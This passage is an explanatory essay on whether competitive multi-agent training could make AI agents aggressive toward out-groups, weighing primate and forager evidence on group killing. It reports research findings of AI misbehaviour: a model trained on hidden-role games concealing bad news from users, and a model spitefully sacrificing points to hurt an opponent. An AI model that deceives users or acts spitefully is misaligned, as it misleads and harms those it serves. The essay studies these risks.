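# Do competitive training environments breed intergroup aggression in learning agents?

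## The question and the argument behind it

Intergroup aggression is harm that members of one group direct at members of another because of their membership. Biologists and anthropologists have long disagreed about whether competition between groups selected for it in apes and humans. Some AI researchers now suspect that a comparable process could occur in machines. Many AI systems learn by competing with other systems or with copies of themselves, and a system rewarded for beating its rivals might also learn to attack them.

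In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) call it plausible that evolution selected for conflict-prone traits in humans, including vengefulness, deception and spitefulness toward out-groups. They add that training several agents together in competitive settings could select for the same traits. They say this might happen if developers pick systems by their performance relative to other systems, so that one agent's loss is another's gain, or if the agents' objectives conflict, as when several agents have the task of controlling one limited resource. The support they cite for extending the argument from human evolution to machines is mostly theoretical.

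An earlier version of the worry has narrower conditions. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton suggested that a machine counterpart to human spite toward outsiders might arise from training in an environment with groups and either scarce resources or selection on how well each group does relative to the others. On this account, competition is not enough unless something also sorts the agents into groups.

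The suspicion bundles together several claims that call for different evidence. Written out, the argument is:

1. Competition between groups selected for coalitional violence in some species. (Coalitional violence is violence that several individuals carry out jointly, usually against outsiders.)
2. Training resembles natural selection in the respects that produced this result.
3. Competition in training makes harm pay.
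4. Agents direct the harm along group lines.
5. The resulting behaviour persists outside training.

Premises 1 and 2 supply an analogy. Premises 3 to 5 describe a mechanism, and they could all be true of artificial agents even if apes had never raided their neighbours. If premise 1 fails because violence between groups of apes or humans has some other origin, the argument loses its precedent, but the mechanism still needs testing. Much the same is true if premise 2 fails, since the biology may be correct without being a guide to what training does. Hammond and colleagues draw the comparison in two ways. They liken gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of a system's internal numbers to improve its score in training, to the development of a single organism, and the choices of developers, consumers and regulators to evolutionary selection. But they also call gradient descent the most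 salient selection pressure on today's most powerful systems.

A failure further down the list weakens the argument more. If competition does not reward harm, agents can win by becoming more skilful and have no reason to attack anyone. They might still turn out hostile for other reasons that Macé and colleagues list, such as imitating vengeful humans, but competition would not be the cause. If agents harm others without regard to group, the result may be dangerous, but it is not intergroup aggression. And if the behaviour does not persist outside training, it is a tactic limited to the training environment.

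### How an agent learns from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. It observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a number the designer has defined, such as one point per apple or one point for a win. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes. Training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more reward over time.

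With several learners the standard framework is the Markov game, a game whose situation changes as the players act. Littman, in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, brought it into the field in 1994. A Markov game has a set of states (where everyone stands, which trees bear fruit) and a set of actions for each agent. A transition function gives the probability of each next state once all the agents have acted, and each agent has its own reward function. Each agent tries to maximise the expected value of

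r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is its immediate reward, r₁ its reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, used 0.99 as their default, at which a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 percent of an immediate one. An agent with that setting can learn to do something that earns nothing now, such as driving off a rival, if doing so raises its later takings.

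The agents in that study each kept an estimate, Q(s, a), of the long-run reward from taking action a in state s. Training repeatedly corrected the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The bracketed term measures the error in the old estimate. It is the reward r plus the discounted value of the best action a′ in the next state s′, minus the old estimate. The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves. Nothing in the formula refers to another agent's welfare. Each learner treats the other as part of its environment, so a rival, like any obstacle, matters through its effect on the learner's reward. If such agents become aggressive, the explanation must be how aggression affects their rewards.

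Self-play trains an agent against copies or earlier versions of itself. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes its use in Go, chess, poker and video games, where it has produced strategies beyond human expertise. Researchers now also apply it to language models. To improve general reasoning, *GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has a language model play both sides of two-player text games, with a reward of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. After a small model had learned from a larger model's games, self-play raised its average score on 13 reasoning benchmarks from 62.5 to 64.9.

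A developer with no interest in conflict may therefore have good reason to train a model on hundreds of zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Macé and colleagues had named large numbers of such games as a possible source of spite toward others in general. The *GameSmith* games provide no evidence about groups, though, because each side has a single player and the same model plays both.

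### Social dilemmas

Most real encounters mix common and conflicting interests. Game theorists study the mixture through social dilemmas, situations in which each party gains by defecting, or fears not to, though all do better if all cooperate. In the simplest version two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect, which gives four payoffs:

- R, the reward to each player when both cooperate
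- P, the punishment to each when both defect
- S, the sucker's payoff to a player who cooperates with a defector
- T, the temptation payoff to a player who defects against a cooperator

Leibo and colleagues count a game as a social dilemma when its payoffs meet four conditions. The first three are that mutual cooperation is better for a player than mutual defection (R > P), being exploited (R > S), and an even chance of exploiting or being exploited (2R > T + S). The fourth is that players have a motive to defect. This can be greed, when exploiting a cooperator is better than mutual cooperation (T > R), fear, when mutual defection is better than being exploited (P > S), or both.

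The Prisoner's Dilemma has both. In their numerical version, with the row player's payoff first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and T = 4, so 2R = 6 exceeds T + S = 4. Defecting always earns a player one point more than cooperating (4 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects). But if both defect, each earns 1, when each could have earned 3 if both had cooperated.

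Defection in this table is not yet aggression, because the harm is a side effect. When a player defects against a cooperator, the defector gains one point and the other player loses three, but the defector would do just as well if the other player lost nothing. Defection is harder to define in a Markov game, where no single action is "defect". Leibo and colleagues apply the word to whole policies, such as one that attacks a rival often, and they have to choose a threshold for how much attacking counts.

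### Scarcity, rank and opposed goals

Whether competition makes harm pay depends on what the agents compete for.

When agents compete over a scarce resource, each agent's reward depends only on what it collects. Removing a rival is worthwhile if the attacker can then collect enough extra to make up for the time and risk of the attack. When the resource is plentiful, the incentive disappears because there is nothing extra to collect.

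Competition for rank works differently, because reward depends on how an agent scores compared with others. Suppose an attack takes c points from the attacker and d points from the victim, and frees no resources. An attacker with an absolute reward, which depends only on its own score, loses c. An attacker whose reward is its own score minus the victim's gains d − c, so attacking raises its reward whenever the victim loses more points than it does, however many apples are on the trees. Subtracting the other player's score also changes the Prisoner's Dilemma above. Two cooperators now get 0 each, as do two defectors, while a lone defector gets +4 and a lone cooperator −4. Because R no longer exceeds P, the players gain nothing by cooperating with each other instead of both defecting, and the game is no longer a social dilemma.

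Spite means accepting a loss in order to make someone else worse off. *neuralFOMO* (2025), a study of envy-like preferences in language models, contains an example. In one exchange, the model Qwen-3-30B began with a cooperative option, but after its opponent made an aggressive move, it switched to one that gave up four of its own points to lower the opponent's score. *neuralFOMO* interprets this as a preference for relative position over absolute payoff. Retaliation would explain the switch about as well, since the opponent had just attacked. The exchange also had only one player on each side, so it shows nothing about groups.

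Agents have opposed goals when one agent's success is the other's failure. In the two-player zero-sum games that Littman analysed, both players share a single reward function, which one tries to maximise and the other to minimise. Littman pointed out that this simplifies the mathematics but excludes cooperation. Harm in such a game is hard to distinguish from competent play, as when a chess player captures a piece.

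Hammond and colleagues treat control of a limited resource as one example of opposed objectives, but separating the two is useful because they lead to different predictions. More apples can end a conflict over apples, but they don't help when one agent's task is to fill the store and the other's is to keep it empty. The structure of the encounter also matters in evolutionary models of preferences. According to *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, simple models favour altruistic preferences where each party's actions raise the other's payoff, and can favour spiteful ones where they lower it.

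### Tactics, dispositions and favouritism

Instrumental aggression is harm an agent does because it raises the agent's own reward, and it stops when it no longer does so. The apple-gathering game of Leibo and colleagues is a clear example. Two players collect apples for one point each, and each can fire a beam. Two hits remove a player from the game for a fixed time. Hits earn no reward, so a player can gain from firing only by having the apples to itself while the other is gone.

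A disposition is a tendency that an agent carries from one situation to others, including ones it was not trained in. The worry about deployed systems is about dispositions, but watching an agent in its training environment cannot establish that it has one, because a useful tactic and a settled tendency look the same while both are rewarded. One way to distinguish them is to make the behavior increasingly disadvantageous to the agent. Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023) did this with helping in *Doing the right thing for the right reason*. They found that agents whose training reward included concern for others were less sensitive to the growing disadvantage than agents with more self-interested rewards. The same procedure should work for harm, though their experiment did not test it.

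Another way is to test the agent in a different setting. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained language models on hidden-role games such as Werewolves, in which a few players conceal that they belong to the opposing team. The reward came essentially from winning or losing. When their main model played on the hidden side, the share of its speeches that framed a player it knew to be innocent rose from 22 percent before this training to 34 percent at the main checkpoint and 40 percent after longer training. They then put the model into ordinary assistant dialogues that gave it a reason to conceal bad news. Outright falsehoods fell from 47 to 31 percent of dialogues over the full run, while concealment and equivocation rose from 27 to 45 percent. The share of truthful answers did not change significantly.

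So a habit rewarded in a team contest did show up outside it, which is the kind of carry-over that premise 5 requires. However, the habit was deception, and the model carried over a style of misleading people without misleading them more often overall. The model also learned to play on both sides, so it had no permanent out-group to turn against.

Spite can be either a tactic or a disposition. When agents are rewarded for rank, spite is a tactic, and it should stop when the scoring changes. Macé and colleagues use the word only for an intrinsic motive to frustrate what others want, which they distinguish from punishment meant to deter.

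The other distinction is between favouring one's own group and being hostile to others. In-group favouritism means treating members of one's own group better than outsiders, with or without a wish to harm the outsiders. Parochial altruism combines help given to one's own group at a personal sacrifice with hostility toward other groups. *Parochial Altruism* (Rusch, Böhm and Herrmann, 2016) describes the hypothesis that these two parts, "in-group love" and "out-group hate", evolved together in humans. They can still vary separately. *Evolutionarily stable in-group favoritism and out-group spite in intergroup conflict* (Konrad and Morath) models a conflict between two groups and finds a set of stable combinations, in which more altruism toward one's own side can offset less spite toward the other.

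An experiment that compares only how an agent treats teammates and rivals cannot separate favouring teammates from penalising rivals. Suppose one agent gives 8 points to teammates and 5 to rivals, and another gives 5 and 2. The gap is 3 in both cases. If both agents give 5 points to strangers who belong to no team, the first favours its teammates and the second penalises its rivals.

### Two teams in one orchard

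Suppose two red foragers and two blue ones are in the same orchard, where any forager can knock another out of play for a minute. A red forager knocks out a blue one beside a tree full of fruit.

If each forager earns reward only from its own apples, the red forager may have hit whoever stood nearest the tree, teammate or not. That is instrumental aggression between individuals, and the colours are incidental. If each team pools its apples, the attacker loses reward by knocking out a teammate but not a blue forager. It now has a reason to choose its target by colour, and the same blow is intergroup aggression, though still instrumental. If both red foragers close in together, it is also coalitional violence. If the orchard is full of fruit and the team with more at the end of the day wins a prize, the attack serves to raise the team's rank rather than to secure food. A red forager that leaves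 ripe apples for its teammate and never attacks a blue forager shows favouritism without hostility.

The blow looks the same throughout, so an observer has to change the orchard and watch what happens to the attacks.

| Change | If attacks on blue foragers stop | If they continue |
|---|---|---|
| Make apples abundant | They served to secure apples | Rank, opposed goals or a disposition may be behind them |
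| Reward each team for its own total only, with apples still abundant | They served rank or opposed goals | A disposition becomes more likely |
| Add foragers that belong to no team | The newcomers may have drawn the attacks | If the newcomers are left alone, blue membership matters |
| Move everyone to a task where attacking earns nothing | They were instrumental | The agents may carry a disposition |

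Each of these tests depends on whether the agents are still learning. Agents that are still learning can discover that attacks no longer increase their reward, whereas agents with a fixed policy may keep attacking merely because the new setting resembles the old one. Continued attacks after a single move to a similar orchard are therefore weak evidence of a disposition, and the evidence gets stronger as the new task looks less like the one in which the agents learned to fight.

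## Did competition select for group violence in apes and humans?

Wild chimpanzees sometimes kill members of neighbouring communities, usually in groups, and so do people. Most other social animals don't, although many are hostile to their neighbours. *The controversial origins of war and peace* (Glowacki, 2024) lists ants, meerkats, banded mongooses and wolves among the exceptions. Competition between groups is far more common than killing between groups, so competition can't be the whole explanation. A defender of premise 1 has to explain what else the species that kill have in common.

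### Killing when it is cheap

The best-known proposal is the imbalance-of-power hypothesis, which the primatologist Richard Wrangham put forward in 1999. Wrangham and Glowacki (2012), in *Intergroup Aggression in Chimpanzees and War in Nomadic Hunter-Gatherers*, restate it and compare it with what field researchers have reported. The reasoning runs like this:

1. Each group defends a territory, and its members' food depends on how much land they can keep their neighbours out of.
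2. The members do not stay together. They split into parties that change in size through the day, a pattern biologists call fission-fusion.
3. A large party from one group therefore sometimes meets a lone member of another.
4. Many attackers can kill one victim at almost no risk, because some hold the victim down while others beat and bite.
5. The death weakens the neighbours. The killers' group wins more of the later contests over land, eats better and raises more young.

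On this account, the killers need not benefit immediately, unlike the apple-gathering agents of Leibo and colleagues. A chimpanzee that kills a member of a neighbouring community when food is plentiful may benefit years later, when the two communities compete for a fruit grove.

The hypothesis also predicts restraint. Wrangham and Glowacki report that when two parties with several males each meet at close quarters, they scream, charge and retreat, sometimes for 45 minutes or more, but rarely touch each other. In most encounters the parties don't come that close, because one hears the other and either calls back or leaves. Lethal attacks occur when several males find a lone male or a mother with her infant. Observers had recorded no wounds on the killers worse than scratches.

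For a single male, joining an attack pays when

Δp × B > C

where B is what he gains if the victim dies, Δp is how much his joining raises the chance of that, and C is the risk and effort of taking part. Overwhelming numbers make C very small. They also make Δp small, since eight attackers hardly need a ninth, and a male who stays at home shares the new land anyway. Wrangham and Glowacki admit that individuals do not seem to benefit in proportion to what they put in. Their answer is that each extra attacker makes a kill more likely and injury less likely for everyone in the party, himself included. They found no reports of chimpanzees rewarding males who join or punishing males who don't.

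"Competition between groups" in premise 1 describes the setting, not whether selection acts on groups or individuals. Wrangham and Glowacki reject the idea that violent groups replaced peaceful ones. Between half and more than 90 percent of females move to another community in each generation, which mixes the groups' genes, and whole communities rarely die out. They conclude that selection must have worked through the reproductive success of individual males.

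### Killings at 22 sites

*Lethal Aggression in Pan Is Better Explained by Adaptive Strategies* (Wilson, Boesch and colleagues, 2014) pooled the records of 18 chimpanzee communities and four communities of bonobos, the chimpanzee's closest relative, because a few dramatic cases could mislead. (*Pan* is the genus that contains both.) The records cover 426 years of observation for chimpanzees and 92 for bonobos. The researchers counted 152 killings by chimpanzees: 58 observed, 41 inferred from strong evidence and 53 only suspected. Fifteen of the 18 chimpanzee communities had at least one killing, while the bonobo communities had a single suspected case in total.

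The pattern of the killings fits the hypothesis well. Males made up 92 percent of the attackers. The victim came from another community in 62 of the 99 observed or inferred cases, even though chimpanzees seldom meet outsiders. At one site, Kanyawara in Uganda, they met outsiders on 1.9 percent of the days researchers followed them. Attackers outnumbered defenders by a median of eight to one in the 30 attacks between communities where researchers knew the numbers on both sides.

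To find out why some communities kill more than others, Wilson and colleagues compared 16 statistical models. Some used measures of human disturbance: whether people had fed the animals, the size of the protected area, and a disturbance rating from each site's director. Others used the number of adult males, the population density, and whether the community belonged to the eastern or western chimpanzees. The model with only the number of adult males and population density did best, and the data supported it 6.8 times as strongly as the model with the three human measures.

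This second result is more fragile than the first. Without Ngogo, a Ugandan community with unusually many males and killings, only density had a clear effect. When the analysis included the suspected killings or the bonobos, only the number of males had one. With only eighteen communities, it is hard to separate causes that tend to occur together.

### Ferguson's objection

Brian Ferguson, an anthropologist at Rutgers University, argues in *Anthropologist Brian Ferguson Challenges Claim that Chimp Violence is Adaptive* that human activity sets off most of the deadly violence, often by making food competition worse. Loggers may destroy fruit trees, or farms around a park may push several chimpanzee communities into the same patch of forest. He thinks the comparison missed this cause because a four-point scale of habitat disturbance can't capture such effects. At Budongo in Uganda, for example,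 early logging improved the chimpanzees' food supply because the trees that grew back were more productive, but later logging harmed it.

He also went through the data by hand. Chimpanzees killed 29 weaned members of other communities in the observed and inferred cases, and 59 percent of those deaths fell within ten of the 426 years of observation, during two outbreaks at Gombe in Tanzania and at Ngogo. The rate was 1.7 killings a year in those ten years, compared with 0.03 in the rest. In a later exchange, *Anthropologist Finds Flaw in Claim that Chimp Raids Are "Adaptive"*, he excluded the outbreaks and found that over the remaining 417 years chimpanzees killed nine weaned males from other communities and eight from their own. He argues that a net advantage of one male in four centuries of observation is negligible if the purpose of killing is to leave rivals with fewer fighters.

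Chimpanzees seldom meet outsiders, so nine deaths outside the community against eight inside still mean that an outsider is in much more danger at each meeting. The count therefore does not show that attackers are indifferent to membership, but it does cast doubt on step 5, the later gain, everywhere except at the two violent sites. The clustering of killings is weaker evidence than Ferguson suggests. He expects killings to cluster when people disrupt a forest, but under Wrangham's hypothesis they should also cluster when a strong community has a weak neighbour.

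Wilson and most of his co-authors replied in *Chimp-Violence Researchers Respond to Criticism on Cross-Check*, on the science writer John Horgan's blog, that feeding by humans is neither necessary nor sufficient for killing. They had evidence of lethal aggression at seven of the eight chimpanzee sites where nobody had ever fed the animals, and the two communities with the highest rates lived at such sites. People did feed the bonobos at Wamba, who have not killed. The baboons at Gombe have lived with the same human disturbance as the chimpanzees there, but observers have never seen them kill in coalitions. Wilson and his co-authors conceded that they could not yet say whether the violence was adaptive, because they lacked data on who took part and who reproduced.

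By this stage the two sides agreed on more than the titles of their works suggest. Ferguson accepts that chimpanzees fight over food and that they can kill without human interference. He denies that they have an inborn tendency to kill outsiders whenever they can do so at little risk, even with nothing immediate to gain. In *Born to Live* he partly accepts a different view, that severe fighting is a direct effort to protect food.

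That difference is testable in principle. If Ferguson is right, chimpanzees should kill more when food is short, while on Wrangham's view they should kill when the odds favour the attackers, which may be more common when food is abundant. The evidence from Ngogo supports Wrangham, since it had the highest killing rate of any site and its forest is productive, with hormone levels indicating that the chimpanzees are well fed. But chimpanzees in a rich forest can still compete sharply for the best trees if there are a great many of them.

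Ferguson has since published a book on the subject. In *Anthropologist Demolishes Claim That War Is in Our Genes*, an interview with Horgan (2025), he says that sustained, war-like killing occurred only twice in nearly 500 years of field observation. He blames human disruptions, including feeding, habitat loss, human diseases, population crashes, playback experiments and climate change. The list is so long that most field sites would have experienced at least one of these at some point, which makes the hypothesis difficult to refute.

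### What the killers gained

Ngogo is also the only place where researchers have traced the effects of killing through territorial gain to reproduction. Between 1998 and 2008, its chimpanzees killed 21 members of neighbouring groups, 13 of them in an area to the northeast. In 2009 they moved into that area and enlarged their territory by 6.4 square kilometres, or 22 percent. *Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression* (Wood, Watts and colleagues, 2025) compares births and infant deaths in the three years before the expansion with those in the three years after.

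| | Before expansion | After expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Births in three years | 15 | 37 |
| Chance that an infant died before age three | 41% | 8% |
| Young surviving to age three, for a female who lives to 50 at these rates | 2.2 | 7.4 |

Births could have risen because there were more females of breeding age, not because of the added land, so Wood and colleagues also estimated each female's yearly chance of giving birth. It rose by a factor of 2.3 (plausible range 1.3 to 4.0). They also checked the fruit supply, which had been rising at Ngogo over the long term. The share of trees in fruit was no higher in the three years after the expansion than in the three years before.

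This is the best evidence so far for step 5, but it comes from one community, with no comparison group that killed without expanding or expanded without killing. The estimated risk of infant death was 5.7 times as high before the expansion as after it, but this estimate is based on few infants and has a range of 1.5 to 21.5. It is also unclear how the killing might have improved infant survival. Mothers may have eaten better, or infants may have been safer because fewer neighbours were left to kill them.

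The study also does not explain why a male would join the attacks rather than stay at home and benefit from what the others do. Ngogo males fathered all the community's infants, so the males benefited as a group, but an argument based on individual selection also has to establish whether the males who did the killing fathered more infants than those who didn't. A benefit in 2010 shows that the behaviour can be beneficial now. For selection to have favoured it in the past, it must have been beneficial often enough over many generations, and the tendency must have been heritable.

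### Former companions

Six years after it took the new land, the Ngogo community began to break up. *Lethal conflict after group fission in wild chimpanzees* (Sandel, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the split using 30 years of observations and an analysis of the animals' social networks. Two clusters, the Western and the Central, became polarised in 2015 and formed separate groups by 2018. Over the next seven years, members of one group attacked the other 24 times, killing at least seven mature males and 17 infants.

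UT Austin's *First Clearly Documented Split in World's Largest Known Chimpanzee Community* puts the Western group at 83 chimpanzees and the Central group at 107 when the separation was complete. The smaller Western group started every attack and suffered none of the deaths, according to the Miami Herald. Scientific American's *Two hundred chimpanzees are embroiled in a 'civil war'* reports that another 14 adolescent or adult Central males disappeared without having shown signs of illness, so the true death toll may be higher.

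These attacks are hard to explain with several simple accounts of group violence, including the idea that chimpanzees attack strangers. The victims had lived, fed and groomed with their attackers for years. Mongabay's *Chimp civil war follows rare community split in a Ugandan national park* (2026) quotes the researchers as saying that they became targets "on the basis of their new group membership". Smithsonian magazine's *These wild chimps have been fighting in a civil war* adds that the Central group's alpha male, whom Western chimpanzees severely injured in 2017, had once belonged to the Western cluster.

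Male chimpanzees stay in the community of their birth, so after a community splits, the males in the other group may well include relatives. This complicates another account, that attackers direct violence at outsiders because outsiders are not kin. A third account, that human warfare depends mainly on markers such as language, religion or ethnicity, has to explain how chimpanzees could divide and kill along the new line without any of these.

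The Western group did the killing, although it had 83 members and the Central group had 107. In their first hostile encounter, in June 2015, the Western party ran and the Central party chased it. The later reversal is compatible with the imbalance-of-power hypothesis, which concerns the numbers present at an attack. A smaller group that travels in large parties can catch a member of a larger, scattered group alone. Sandel's team has suggested something similar, according to ScienceBlog's *Chimpanzee Civil War Rewrites What We Know About Violence*: cohesion built on lasting relationships could outweigh raw numbers. But if cohesion decides who attacks whom, the number of males in each community, the variable Wilson and colleagues used, is only a rough guide to power.

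The infants raise a further difficulty, because they were 17 of the 24 known dead, and killing an infant deprives the neighbours of a fighter only years later, if at all. Ferguson had already pointed out that of the eight infants of known sex killed in other communities, four were female. A strategy aimed at future rivals should spare the females, who might one day join the killers' community.

The split is harder to explain on Ferguson's position than the earlier killings were, because people had never fed the Ngogo chimpanzees. The only comparable case, at Gombe in the 1970s, involved chimpanzees that people regularly fed bananas. Live Science's *Chimpanzees in Uganda are locked in a deadly 'civil war'* describes how males of one Gombe faction killed all six males and an adult female of the other over four years. Sandel suspects that an exceptionally large community, competition over food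 and mates, changes of alpha male, and the loss to disease of males who had linked the two clusters all contributed to the Ngogo split. Ferguson's list includes human diseases, so whether that disease came from people matters to his case.

Genetic evidence suggests that chimpanzee communities split permanently about once every 500 years. Such splits are so rare that selection is very unlikely to have shaped a special response to former companions. The chimpanzees more likely have a general way of treating members of other groups, and applied it to their former companions after the split.

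### Human foragers

Premise 1 also makes a claim about humans, for which the evidence is weaker and the dispute more bitter. Glowacki calls the two camps deep rooters, who think war goes far back in human evolution, and shallow rooters, who think it arose late, mostly with settled life and farming. Both camps use recent nomadic hunter-gatherers as the closest available evidence of how earlier people lived.

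Wrangham and Glowacki studied only nomadic foragers whose neighbours were also nomadic foragers, since people living beside powerful farmers or states may avoid fighting because they would lose. Six such regions were described well enough to study, including the Andaman Islands, Australia and western Alaska. All six had evidence of violence between societies, such as ambushes, killings of trespassers or border land that nobody dared to use. The usual attack was a surprise raid. On the Andaman Islands, small groups of men tried to kill an isolated enemy and escape without losses.

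But human raids were riskier than chimpanzee raids. In 58 recorded fights between societies in western Alaska, the attackers won 40 and lost 16, and the losing side was mostly massacred. Foragers also honoured brave warriors and ridiculed fearful ones, which chimpanzees don't do. Wrangham and Glowacki suspect that culture explains the extra risk people take. Others think humans evolved to be ready to sacrifice themselves in war, as models of parochial altruism propose.

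Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg, two leading shallow rooters, reached the opposite conclusion in a 2013 study. As Glowacki describes it, they found 148 individual killings in ethnographies of 21 mobile forager societies. Only 34 percent were between groups, and they concluded that foragers are not especially warlike. The proportion depends on how doubtful cases are handled. Adding 13 killings that they had excluded raises it to 43 percent, and a later reanalysis that dropped the unclear cases put it at 50.8 percent.

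Glowacki's main complaint is that societies were recorded as having no war deaths when their ethnographies described war but gave no count of the dead. The sample lists the Yukaghir of Siberia as a people without war, yet the source ethnography describes them as constantly on the lookout for neighbouring peoples to kill, and mentions watchmen posted against raids. He adds that deaths from violence between groups need not outnumber those from violence within groups for selection to act, just as predators can shape the evolution of a species they seldom catch.

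Glowacki is a party to this dispute, since he wrote the 2012 review with Wrangham, but the coding problem he points out is real. He acknowledges that his own side's evidence also has a gap, because the survey of six regions established that war occurred but didn't measure how often it occurred or how many people died. The survey also excluded most of the peaceful societies. Wrangham and Glowacki examined 21 nomadic societies from Fry's list of peoples without war and found that at least 13 lived under stronger neighbours. That is a good reason not to treat those societies as models of the distant past, but it doesn't show that they were violent before they came under those neighbours.

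Archaeology has not settled how old group killing is. Shallow rooters stress that clear evidence of it is recent. Scientific American's *Chimp Guy Knocks Baboon Guy's Upbeat View of Human War* reports that the neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky dates the oldest clear-cut case to no more than 14,000 years ago. He probably means the cemetery at Jebel Sahaba in the Nile Valley, where at least 61 people were buried and 41 of them had injuries. Glowacki replies that there are hardly any older skeletons. Only about a dozen sites in Africa have informative human remains from the preceding 200,000 years, and most of the finds are teeth and fragments. Arrows often kill without marking bone, and injuries from a raid look the same as injuries from a murder.

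He estimates that 20 to 30 of 61 very old skeletons with injuries were hurt in fights between groups, if the share of violence that occurred between groups was the same among early foragers as in Fry and Söderberg's sample of societies. He calls this estimate extremely rough, and it assumes much of what is in dispute. The absence of early massacres is weak evidence against early war, but there is also little positive evidence for it.

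Glowacki takes a position between the camps. He doubts that anyone can trace war or peace to the last common ancestor of humans, chimpanzees and bonobos, which lived six to nine million years ago and may have resembled none of them. He thinks it likely that small-scale raiding and cooperation between groups both go back at least to the beginnings of our own species, and that both affected who survived and reproduced.

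### Rivals that do not kill

Competition between groups does not seem to be enough to produce killing. Bonobo groups often fight when they meet, but researchers have not reported a killing between groups. At the Lomako site, 35 percent of encounters involved physical aggression. At LuiKotale, 47 percent of 19 encounters included large-scale attacks by coalitions, often with injuries. Bonobo males are also aggressive toward one another more often than chimpanzee males are. Yet members of different bonobo groups sometimes groom each other and share food.

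So rivalry, coalitions and even bloodshed can all be present without lethal raiding. Researchers have suggested several reasons why bonobos lack it. Bonobo females form strong alliances that may keep male coalitions in check. Bonobos also seem to face less competition over food, so an attacker would gain less by killing, and their parties are more stable in size, so an attacker would less often find a victim alone. The imbalance-of-power hypothesis would predict less killing under these last two conditions. But chimpanzees and bonobos differ in several ways at once, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. The statistical contrast is also smaller than their reputations suggest. In the data of Wilson and colleagues, eastern chimpanzees killed at a clearly higher rate than bonobos, but western chimpanzees did not.

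Relations between groups also vary within a single species, as they do in humans. The primatologist Frans de Waal, quoted in *Tribal violence comes naturally to chimpanzees* (Weiler, 2014), observed that people in most places live peacefully beside their neighbours most of the time, trade with them and marry them. Archaeologists have found signs of trade in stone tools from about 300,000 years ago. The Ona of Tierra del Fuego, whom Wrangham and Glowacki cite for shooting strangers on sight, also had a ceremony for ending blood feuds, in which members of the hostile groups shot blunted arrows at each other and then resumed friendly relations.

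More competition also doesn't reliably lead to more war. Glowacki reviews some studies that link war to crowding or scarcity and others, including a comparison of 87 societies, that find no link. In the Nile Valley, earlier, sparser populations had more injuries from violence than the denser ones that followed. Human groups short of food can raid, but they can also trade, intermarry or agree to share in bad years. Chimpanzees have few of these options, and nobody has reported them making peace with another community.

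### Conditional strategy or fixed drive

A fixed drive to attack outsiders would not explain why chimpanzee parties of similar strength shout and withdraw, why killing rates differ so much between communities, or how the same human societies can raid each other in one generation and intermarry in another.

The chimpanzee evidence fits a conditional strategy better, and such a strategy does not require males to calculate the odds. Selection need only have favoured males who become bold in company and cautious when alone near a border.

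Ferguson's alternative could still be right, even though chimpanzees tend to attack when they are likely to win and the survivors' young at Ngogo did better afterwards. An animal with no special tendency to kill, but intelligent enough to fight over food and avoid fights it might lose, would produce much of the same record. The killing of infants and the uneven history of killing outside Gombe and Ngogo fit his view more easily than they fit an evolved strategy for removing rival males.

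The claim has to be even weaker for humans. Wrangham and Glowacki themselves say it is unknown whether people evolved psychological adaptations for war, and Wood and colleagues leave open whether the process they saw at Ngogo played any part in human evolution.

Premise 1 therefore holds only under certain conditions. Competition between groups probably favoured killing outsiders in chimpanzees, and possibly in humans, when attackers could catch victims alone at little risk and keep what they won. A training environment with rival groups but without those conditions is closer to the bonobo case, and the biological precedent gives no reason to expect lethal raiding there.

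## When do evolutionary models favour harming outsiders?

Human raiders risk more than chimpanzees do but still share their winnings with those who stay at home, so natural selection should favour staying at home. Theorists have built mathematical models to find out when it would still favour raiding. Because they must specify every loss and gain, the models also show exactly which conditions must hold for selection to favour harming outsiders.

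### Two traits that need each other

The best-known model is from *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (Choi and Bowles, 2007). In its simulated population of foragers, each individual is either altruistic or not, and either parochial (hostile to other groups) or tolerant. Only parochial altruists fight. Non-altruists, even parochial ones, will not risk their lives for the group.

Each simulation has 20 groups of 26 adults. One generation runs like this:

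1. Each group meets another. The meeting turns hostile with probability 1 − T₁T₂, where T₁ and T₂ are the shares of tolerant members in the two groups.
2. In a peaceful meeting, each tolerant member gains something from every tolerant member of the other group. Parochial members gain nothing.
3. A hostile meeting leads to war with a probability equal to the gap between the two groups' shares of fighters, so evenly matched groups leave each other alone.
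4. In a war, 14 percent of the fighters on both sides die. The group with more fighters either wins or draws, and a bigger lead gives it a better chance of winning. If it wins, a share of the losing group's survivors also dies. That share is 2.5 times the gap in fighters, so a lead of 40 percentage points is enough to kill everyone.
5. Children of randomly chosen couples in the winning group fill the empty places in both groups.
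6. Within each group, every altruist pays 0.01 to produce a benefit of 0.02, which all 26 members share equally. Couples then have children in proportion to their payoffs, and a quarter of the new generation moves to other groups.

Suppose half of one group and 30 percent of another are fighters, and 40 and 60 percent of their members, respectively, are tolerant. A meeting between them turns hostile with probability 1 − 0.4 × 0.6, or 76 percent. A fifth of hostile meetings lead to war, so the overall chance of war is about 15 percent. If the stronger group wins, it loses about two of its 13 fighters. The weaker group loses about one of its eight fighters in battle and then half of its remaining members, which opens about a dozen places for the winners' children.

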